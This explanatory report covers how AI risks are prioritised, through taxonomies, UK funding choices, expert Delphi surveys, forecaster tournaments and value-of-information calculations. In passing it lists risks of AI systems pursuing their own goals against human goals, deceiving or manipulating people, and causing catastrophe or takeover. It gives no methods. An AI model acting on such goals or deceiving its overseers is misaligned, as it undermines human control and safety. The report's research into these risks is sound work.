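# Finding out which AI risks matter most: surveys, tests, trials, monitoring and incident reports

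## Why is it hard to say which AI risks matter most?

Artificial intelligence can do harm in many ways, from judging a job application unfairly to helping someone build a biological weapon, and the money and attention available to prevent these harms are limited. AI risk prioritisation means deciding which harms to deal with first and how much to spend on each. Governments, charitable funders, research institutes and AI companies all have to do this, and they disagree about the order.

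The British government had to choose which AI risks to spend on in October 2026, when it announced about £600 million of funding, most of it for defence against health and security threats from AI. Biosecurity got the largest share, with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The AI Security Institute, the state body that tests the most powerful AI models before their release, got another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* divides the £130 million for cyber defence into £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that looks for weak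 points in critical infrastructure. Research on AI's economic impact got £23 million, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*.

A civil servant who had to defend this split would need to compare a pandemic that may never happen, hacking that happens every day, and job losses that might build up over a decade, even though the three have no natural common unit.

### Risk areas and where they overlap

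Ranking needs a list to start from. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, set out to make one by collecting the lists that already existed. They searched for published classifications of AI risk, extracted each category and sorted the results into a public database, which has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. A single update added about 200 categories, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) records. The database has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Each subdomain is a risk area, meaning a class of possible harms that people assess as one item. The areas, slightly shortened from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, are:

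| Domain | Risk areas |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities of AI systems and attacks on them |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
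| Malicious actors | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and decline in employment quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
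| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals; AI possessing dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

The frameworks that went into the database covered 8 of the 24 areas on average, and none covered more than 20. Two organisations that each rank the risks of AI may therefore be ranking different sets of risks.

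The areas also overlap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study in which 272 experts rated the 24 areas, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put a harm under cyberattacks and weapons if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon. They put it under dangerous capabilities if misuse, misaligned goals or an accident could each cause it. They concede that an AI system that helps someone synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. A funder who adds up the harm across areas may therefore count the same attack twice.

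Competitive dynamics are hard to rank because they contribute to other risks. A race between developers increases the chance that one of them releases an unsafe system, and the resulting harm, such as a cyberattack, is listed as a separate risk. Ranking the two means comparing a cause with one of its effects. Risks are also hard to compare when their names have more than one meaning. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. Two officials who both put privacy first may want quite different programmes.

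One way to handle the overlaps is to compare risk pathways, the chains of steps by which an AI system or its use leads to a particular harm. The pathway from a chatbot's answer to the release of a pathogen would then be counted only once, whichever area it falls under. But comparing pathways takes far more work than listing risks, and the database alone is not enough to rank them, since Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. The number of entries under a heading reflects how often people have written about it.

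### What "matters most" can mean

Someone who calls a risk the most important may mean any of several things. One is severity, or how much harm the risk would cause if it happened. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* shows the five-level severity scale that the 272 experts used. "Negligible" covers at most minor injuries or losses under $10,000. "Substantial" begins at one death or $1 million, and "catastrophic" at more than a million deaths or $100 billion.

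Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. The period matters because a 10% chance per year and a 10% chance by 2030 are different claims. For harms that recur, the useful figure is the base rate, the number of events per unit of exposure, such as per user or per year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If a harm happened to one user in a million each week, a very low rate, there would still be about 700 cases a week.

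Multiplying a risk's severity by its likelihood gives the expected harm, but doesn't show who would suffer it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides vulnerability into exposure (how much a group's people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it) and sensitivity (how badly the group would suffer if the harm occurred). A bank and a welfare claimant may both depend on the same faulty scoring model, but the claimant has much less to fall back on.

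Then there is the question of what AI adds. People ran scams long before language models existed, so total fraud losses overstate AI's contribution. The level of harm, or of human performance, that would exist without the AI system is the baseline, and uplift is the difference that access to AI makes to what people can do, measured against it. Suppose 20 of 100 novices can complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 26 of 100 can do it when they have an AI model as well. The uplift is six percentage points. The figure of 26 alone, without the 20, would be close to useless. (The baseline matters less for some remedies. Countermeasures against a pathogen work whether or not an AI system helped to make it, so Britain's £65 million could do good even if AI's uplift to bioterrorists turned out to be nil.)

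Tractability is how much of a risk a given effort would remove. Neglect is how little others are already doing about the risk, which matters because the first money spent on a problem often achieves more than later spending. Direct measures of neglect are scarce. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 governance documents cover each risk area. Security vulnerabilities were among the best covered, and power centralisation was among the five least covered, although the 272 experts placed it among the five most severe. These ratings are at most weak evidence of neglect, because the documents are mainly American and federal, the model tended to overstate their coverage, and the text of a bill is a poor measure of how much money is spent on a risk.

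### Two risks and one budget

The largest risk is not always the one to reduce first. Suppose risk A has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and risk B a 2% chance of causing 200 units. The expected harm is 0.10 × 100 = 10 units for A and 0.02 × 200 = 4 units for B, so A is the larger risk. A ministry can afford one of two programmes, which cost the same. The programme for A would cut A's expected harm by 5%, or 0.5 units. The programme for B would cut B's by half, or 2 units. The ministry should fund the programme for B, because it prevents four times as much harm for the same money.

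According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. A would then get two and a half times as much effort as B. This rule is reasonable for an organisation that knows nothing about how easily each risk can be reduced, but here it puts A and B in the wrong order.

Neglect can change the answer again. Suppose each further programme for B halves the remaining risk. The second programme then removes 1 unit, the third removes 0.5, the same as the first programme for A, and the fourth removes 0.25. If other funders have already paid for three programmes on B, the next one should go to A.

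Errors in the inputs could also change the decision. B leads by a factor of four, so its lead disappears if the true chance of B is 0.5% instead of 2%, or if the programme removes an eighth of the risk instead of half. That is a small margin for estimates of AI risk. Saeri and colleagues describe their experts' probabilities as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms because the two agree to within a factor of ten.

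### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the harms that people fear most have never happened. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past ones, but there are no past AI-enabled pandemics to count. A few years without a disaster are also weak evidence about the risk. If a disaster had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of four years passing without one would still be about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If the annual chance were 1%, it would be about 96%. Four years without a disaster therefore do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk, and that difference would easily reverse the ministry's decision. Even for harms that are clearly happening, such as AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

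AI systems also change faster than researchers can study them. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that pace held, the length of task that agents could complete would grow about fivefold in the eighteen months a study might take from design to publication. A risk can also change within days. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, The Straits Times reported. Eastern Eye added that nobody had reported a successful attack, so it is unclear whether the episode should raise estimates of the harm AI hacking does or only of the harm it could do. Policymakers can act on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late.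 Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

AI companies hold much of the evidence. They can see what users ask for, how often safeguards block a request and what their own tests find. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, which summarizes findings by Bengio and colleagues, notes that developers often keep key information proprietary. Some of the evidence that state-linked groups use AI in cyber operations comes from the companies' own security analyses. An outsider who reads one learns of some cases, but not how many the company missed or how many users it looked at, and so can't calculate how common such use is. Thompson warns that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

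More data would help, but it would not end the argument over which AI risks matter most, because part of that argument is about values. A factual disagreement is about how the world is or what will happen in it, so some observation could in principle show one side to be wrong. People who disagree about values can accept the same facts and still differ about what counts as harm, or how much weight to give it.

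Britain's institute has already faced such a dispute. When it was founded in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave it a remit that ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The two sides may well differ on facts, such as how many people biased systems affect. But even if they agreed on every figure, one could still care most about preventing a rare catastrophe, and the other about people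 whom existing systems already treat unfairly.

Instruments that look technical also contain value judgements. On the severity scale, "substantial" harm starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, while "catastrophic" harm starts at a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. This equates one death with $1 million at the first threshold and $100,000 at the second. The top level also covers both a loss of just over $100 billion and a threat to humanity's existence. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. No experiment could determine the right figure. The scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the experts struggled to rate AI welfare.

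The same goes for the "units" in the budget example. Someone who gives the people harmed by A more than four times the weight of those harmed by B would fund A first, and no measurement of either risk would prove them wrong. When two people rank risks differently, it therefore helps to ask each which finding would change their mind. If neither can name one, the disagreement is probably about values, and more research is unlikely to end it.

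Researchers can draw on several kinds of evidence for the factual part. They can ask experts and forecasters for their judgement, test what AI systems can do, and run controlled trials in which only some participants have access to AI. They can also observe how people use released systems and record incidents in which something went wrong.

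## What do surveys of experts say about the order of AI risks?

Expert surveys are the quickest way to rank AI risks. In a few weeks, a few hundred specialists can rate harms that nobody has measured yet, and they can compare a pandemic with job losses, which no laboratory test can do. But the ratings are opinions, so their value depends on who gave them, what exactly the survey asked, and how often similar experts have been right before.

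Saeri and colleagues made the most direct attempt at a ranking, using the Delphi method to study 24 risk areas. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see each other's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for famous participants to sway the others, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently.

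### How the 272-expert study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited by emailing people from a database of researchers and conference attendees, asking participants to nominate colleagues, putting a sign-up form online and approaching professional networks. They invited 826 people through the emails and nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants presumably came through the form and the networks, for which the response rate is unknown. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk. Participants came from 37 countries, but about 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Nine worked for a leading AI company.

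The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of the group's answers, along with other experts' comments and an AI-written summary of those comments, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the areas where they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

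Experts rated each risk by dividing 100 points among the five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. The researchers turned the points into a score by numbering the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and taking the weighted average. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a web page from the group that ran the study, gives the example of an expert who assigns 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, from negligible to catastrophic. The score is (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55.

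The experts did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies continue what they already do but add no new protections against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five areas with the highest severity under business as usual, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk area | Experts in the area | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Same chance with mitigations |
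|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: three at 12% (dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm) and two at 11% (power centralisation, inequality and unemployment). No risk fell below 5%.

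The mitigations changed the order of the risks. Competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%. Environmental harm, which is not among the five most severe risks under business as usual, ended level with dangerous capabilities. One expert wrote that AI's use of energy would continue whatever governments did, and others may have thought the same. But only 34 people rated environmental harm, the fewest for any area.

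### How firm is the ranking?

The scores are too close together to give a reliable order. The first and fifth risks differ by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, while moving from business as usual to mitigations lowered the typical risk's score by 0.44, almost nine times as much. The intervals for catastrophic harm also overlap, with dangerous capabilities going down to 16.9% and false information going up to 18.1%. Overlap doesn't prove that two risks are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but the intervals understate the real uncertainty. They show only how much the average would vary if the researchers had drawn a different group of similar experts, and they leave out any error that the whole panel shares.

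Different people also rated different risks. If specialists in one area are more pessimistic than specialists in another, their area moves up the ranking even though few people have compared the two areas directly. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own subjects.

Another problem is that averaging treats the five levels as equal steps, although each level means far more deaths than the one below it. If a panel is certain that a risk will cause "substantial" harm, meaning 1 to 99 deaths, the risk scores 3. If the panel sees a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe, the risk also scores 3 (0.5×1 + 0.5×5). Yet the expected number of deaths is at most 99 in the first case and at least 500,000 in the second.

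A government that cares mainly about disasters should rank the risks by their chance of catastrophe instead, which gives a different list. The experts put that chance at about 17% for AI systems that pursue their own goals and 12.8% for false information, which would drop out of the top five.

But the chance of catastrophe is also hard to interpret, because a purely financial loss can count as one. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot with six experts because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Even the higher threshold is only $20 billion a year if experts add up losses over five years. One expert on discrimination seems to have done this, arguing that it would be extremely difficult to keep the harm from biased AI below $20 billion a year. For this expert, a catastrophe could consist of millions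 of unfair decisions about jobs and loans, without any single disaster.

Another expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. This is the baseline question again, and two experts who expect the same future could give very different ratings if they answer it differently.

The order changed again when all 272 experts saw the full list of 24 areas and chose up to three that worried them most. If everyone had picked three at random, each area would have been chosen by about 12.5% of the experts. Cyberattacks and weapons was the most common choice, but only 26.8% picked it. Next were power centralisation (23.5%); disinformation, surveillance and influence (22.1%); and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each).

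Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but only 20th in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people outside the field, or that experts care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture. The second explanation is plausible here because the scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and breaches of privacy, but has no column for emotional dependence or lost skills.

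Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't ask how tractable each risk is. The difference between their two scenarios isn't a reliable measure of this. The experts estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. That may mean money does most good there, but the researchers warn that a large drop may also mean that protections are already on the way, or that a higher starting figure leaves more room to fall. They also kept the description of the mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law. Neither the researchers nor the experts said what the mitigations would cost.

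Combining the 24 probabilities into a single forecast would also be a mistake, because the risks are not independent. A single AI-designed pandemic could count under several of them. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But if all the experts' catastrophes were the same few events under different names, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest probability for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability and caution readers not to infer it.

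Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. (Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.) They chose specialists over practised forecasters because telling 24 technical areas apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, repeated by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. The two guidelines they cite for this come from American dam safety, where engineers can inspect the dam and study past failures, so the limits are hard to apply to uncalibrated opinions.

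The same three risks are among the five highest by severity, the five most common concerns, and the five that stay above 10% with mitigations. They are dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, and power centralisation. A funder could reasonably use this to decide which risks to examine first. A 0.02 difference in score would be a much weaker reason to give one of the three more money than another. Dangerous capabilities and weapons also overlap so much that they may partly be one risk.

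### Surveys that asked different questions

A much larger survey gives almost the opposite impression. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 emails to researchers who had recently published AI papers. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the written answers by hand into about 50 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, such as human extinction, made up 3.4% of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that public debate gives too much prominence to extreme risks, and that most researchers see AI as a more normal technology.

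The 3.4% is the share of answers that mentioned existential risk, not an estimate of how likely extinction is. Someone could believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation, because they see it every day. Some worries about losing control of AI were also counted in other categories, which included alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12%, which is more than the share for malicious use, although some answers may be counted more than once. But combining the categories for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use gives a larger share, nearly 25% of answers. Researchers in this survey worried mainly about what people do with AI, and this finding depends little on how the categories are grouped.

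The survey's ranking can also depend on who takes part. About 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men. Only 18% of the respondents were women. If half had been women and the other shares had stayed the same, about 6% of all answers would have named bias, and bias would have moved from eighth place to fifth. About 5% of respondents who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't.

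O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes people who started the survey but didn't finish it. They expect that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer. They collected the answers in June and July 2024, almost two years before they published them, so the survey can't show what researchers think of the systems that came later.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about tractability, but they ranked research topics instead of risks. They asked experts to rate two statements about each of 105 topics in AI reliability and security, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that solving the topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that spending $10 million on the topic over two years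 would lead to significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

Tractability made a large difference to the scores. Experts gave the same importance rating, 4.75, to tests for deception and manipulation by AI models and to access controls that protect AI systems from intruders. But they rated the tests 4.25 for tractability and the access controls only 2.75, so the tests scored about 20 and the access controls about 13. O'Brien and colleagues point out that access controls may still be a good investment for a government with much more than $10 million.

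The ranking is fragile, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and only 3 to 16 of them rated each leading topic. Research into predicting which new abilities appear as models get larger ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Three people rated its importance, and all gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, it would have dropped to third place.

O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had written leading papers on each topic, so many participants were probably judging their own field. All but one participant found at least one topic both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal to funders, but people who have chosen to work on a topic would probably call it important and tractable anyway. The survey is more useful as a model for asking about tractability than as a guide to spending the next $10 million.

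### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

Specialists in a risk may overestimate it, since worrying about a risk is one reason to specialise in it. One way to check is to compare their estimates with those of superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to improve predictions, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the risks of several kinds of disaster and tried to persuade one another.

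Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Experts saw a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters saw a 1% chance. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups' estimates differed about sixfold for extinction and about twofold for the catastrophe. These estimates cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, although people sometimes quote the 6% and 1% as estimates for AI. For extinction from AI alone, Saeri and colleagues cite roughly 3% from the same tournament.

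Karger mentions two simple explanations for the gap, and both could be true. Superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, and experts may be biased towards thinking the risk is high. The difficulty of judging very small probabilities could also help explain why the gap was wider for extinction than for the less extreme catastrophe. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1% and 0.01%, though the first is a hundred times the second, and Karger admits that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of such rare events.

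Participants who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for others, which suggests that they disagreed partly about how fragile the world is, and not only about AI. More discussion may not settle this kind of disagreement. In a later adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views studied the question together but changed their views very little, although both sides thought that very powerful AI was likely by 2100.

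The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding report, says the aim is to find out what each group believes about AI's future and why. When the panel had 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, the institute called it the most rigorous ongoing source of expert forecasts about AI.

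According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the ninth and latest wave covered risks directly, with questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, smaller disasters caused by AI, losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracy in large economies. The experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance of happening by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

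"Catastrophe" refers to different events in the surveys, so this estimate need not contradict the one from the 272 experts. Those experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, which is about 70 times as high.

| Study | Event | By | Group | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or equivalent harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | AI risk experts | 21.5% |
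| Repeated panel, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of humanity dies, because of AI | 2030 | AI experts | 0.3% |
| Repeated panel, Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of humanity dies, because of AI | 2050 | AI experts | 2% |
| 2022 tournament, Rodriguez and Harris | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 2100 | Experts | 20% |
| 2022 tournament, Rodriguez and Harris | At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 2100 | Superforecasters | 9% |

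Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the panel's threshold is 800 times as high as that of Saeri and colleagues, and no financial loss can meet it. Both results could be right, or both could be wrong. Because the thresholds differ, we can't tell how much of the gap between the results comes from the events the experts were asked about and how much comes from which experts were asked.

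Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the evidence on accuracy comes from shorter forecasts, on which superforecasters have a good record. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Karger adds that in government-funded tournaments, crowds of ordinary people were as accurate as experts in some fields, and perhaps more so. But a good record on elections and wars is weak evidence that someone can forecast events that have never happened.

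There is little evidence yet about which group predicts AI progress better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the panel's fourth wave included questions about AI research and development, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the construction of very large computing facilities. Researchers can compare the answers with what happens to see which group was more accurate.

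There is one early hint that superforecasters were too cautious in predicting AI progress. The fifth wave of the institute's survey asked them when AI would beat them at forecasting. When the institute presented the results in February 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for their views. Hindustan Times reports that by July, an analysis by the institute suggested AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. If Good Judgment was right, this may have happened sooner than many superforecasters expected. However, one test is weak evidence, and Good Judgment has an interest in the answer.

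So there is no good reason yet to trust only one of the groups about catastrophes. The sixfold gap matters in practice, because in the example of the ministry with two programmes, a fourfold error in one probability was enough to change the decision. The ministry could do the calculation with each group's figure. If the same programme comes out better both times, the ministry doesn't need to know which group is right. If not, its choice depends on a disagreement that surveys alone have failed to settle.

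Some critics think governments shouldn't use such numbers at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of extinction from AI look scientific but don't come from a tested model or method. It also argues that a government that restricts people's freedom has to give reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's guess is not enough. The essay doesn't oppose forecasting in general, and one of its authors advises the institute's panel. Karger replies that politicians who debate these risks already rely on forecasts, usually unstated, and that written probabilities at least let people see where they disagree. People ranking risks can accept both points, because the numbers can help locate a disagreement even though they can't by themselves justify an expensive or coercive policy.

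### What would make surveys more useful?

Repeating a survey would show whether opinions change as evidence comes in. Saeri and colleagues questioned their experts over three months in 2025, and they recommend tracking such judgements over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel does this, but it did not repeat a question until its eighth wave, about a year after the panel began, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. A fair comparison requires the same wording, and researchers have to check whether an average moved because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

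AI systems could make surveys much cheaper to repeat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a website on which several AI models search the web and estimate the chance of catastrophes every week. The models can also answer conditional questions, such as how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. Conditional questions matter most to policymakers, but the models' skill at answering them is the least certain. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The models' estimates of catastrophe are also as hard to check as anyone else's, and the models may repeat human errors because they learn from what people have written.

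Short-term questions would help show which experts' judgement deserves more weight. A survey about cybercrime in 2050 could also ask about reported losses next year, and researchers could then compare each answer with the official figure. If an expert is very confident about next year but badly wrong, their forecast for 2050 should probably get less weight. This works better for risks such as fraud, where the same kind of harm happens every year, than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

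Scoring also requires clear questions. In its first wave, the institute asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been rapid. The average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake. The two claims differ because an expert could be almost certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to say it was rapid.

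Wider samples would make the results less dependent on who volunteers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest paying participants and asking them to state their own research area, so that analysts can see whether people favour their own field. Saeri and colleagues suggest giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. Neither step would fully correct for people who don't take part because they think the subject is overblown. Surveys could also ask every expert to rate a few of the same risks, so that analysts can see which groups give high ratings to everything and adjust for it.

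The severity scale also needs work. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study in which experts would agree on which harms belong at the same level. A simpler change would be to ask about deaths and financial losses separately, so that readers could tell a pandemic from five years of fraud. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, which is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". It needs at least one more level at the top to separate a million deaths from extinction. Each question should state whether experts should count all harm or only the harm that AI adds.

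A survey can show a funder where money does the most good only if it asks about tractability, and none of these changes would add that question. O'Brien and colleagues found that experts will answer such a question if it names a sum and a deadline. Saeri and colleagues propose another Delphi study, this one on how effective and tractable different mitigations are. In it, researchers could ask what $10 million over two years would achieve against each of the main risks.

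## Which new evidence would change that order?

Surveys can give a funder a shortlist of serious risks, but experts still disagree widely with superforecasters about how likely the worst outcomes are. More research might narrow that disagreement, but it costs money, and a more precise estimate prevents no harm unless it changes someone's choice. Before paying for a study, a funder should therefore ask which of its possible results would lead to a different decision.

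### What a test is worth to someone who has to choose

The value of information is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from seeing a piece of evidence before choosing:

value of information = expected result of choosing after seeing the evidence − expected result of the best choice without it

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A will certainly prevent 40 units of harm. Programme B has a 30% chance of preventing 100 units and otherwise prevents none, perhaps because it guards against a kind of attack that may be impossible. On average B prevents 0.3 × 100 = 30 units, so without more evidence the funder should choose A.

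Now suppose a study could show for certain whether B would work. There is a 30% chance it would show that B works, and the funder would then switch to B and prevent 100 units. Otherwise the funder would stay with A and prevent 40. On average, the funder would prevent 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 units. That is 18 more than without the study, so knowing for certain whether B would work is worth 18 units.

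Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not B works. The chance of a correct positive result is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of a false positive is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After a positive result, the chance that B works is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. B then prevents about 63 units on average, compared with 40 for A, so the funder switches to B. After a negative result, the chance that B works is only about 10%, and the funder stays with A. The overall average is 0.24 × 100 + 0.62 × 40 = 48.8 units, so the test is worth 8.8 units, less than half as much as perfect knowledge.

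If A prevented 70 units instead of 40, the same test would be worth nothing, because a positive result would raise B's average to only 63 units and the funder would still choose A. Perfect knowledge would still be worth 9 units, because there is a 30% chance of learning that B prevents 30 units more than A. An imperfect test would have to be right more than about 84% of the time before a positive result could justify switching to B. Whether a test is worth buying therefore depends on how far apart the options are, as well as on the test's accuracy.

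The ministry in the earlier example had a programme that prevented four times as much harm as the alternative. A study that could at most halve the estimate for that programme would be worthless to the ministry, however well it was done. A study that could cut the estimate to a tenth might be worth a lot. The funder also has to weigh the value of any study against its price and the harm that occurs during the wait for results.

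### Measuring how much an answer changes a belief

This calculation needs a list of options and an estimate of what each would achieve. Researchers who study disagreement about AI usually have neither, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses the same name for a different measure, how much someone expects an answer to change their beliefs. It applies this measure to possible cruxes. A crux is an observable question whose answer would noticeably change someone's estimate of a risk.

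McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, base the measure on a standard way of comparing two probabilities, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let r be someone's present estimate of the risk and c the chance that the crux event happens. Let r₁ be their estimate of the risk if it happens, and r₀ their estimate if it doesn't. Then:

value of information = c × D(r₁, r) + (1 − c) × D(r₀, r)

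where D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

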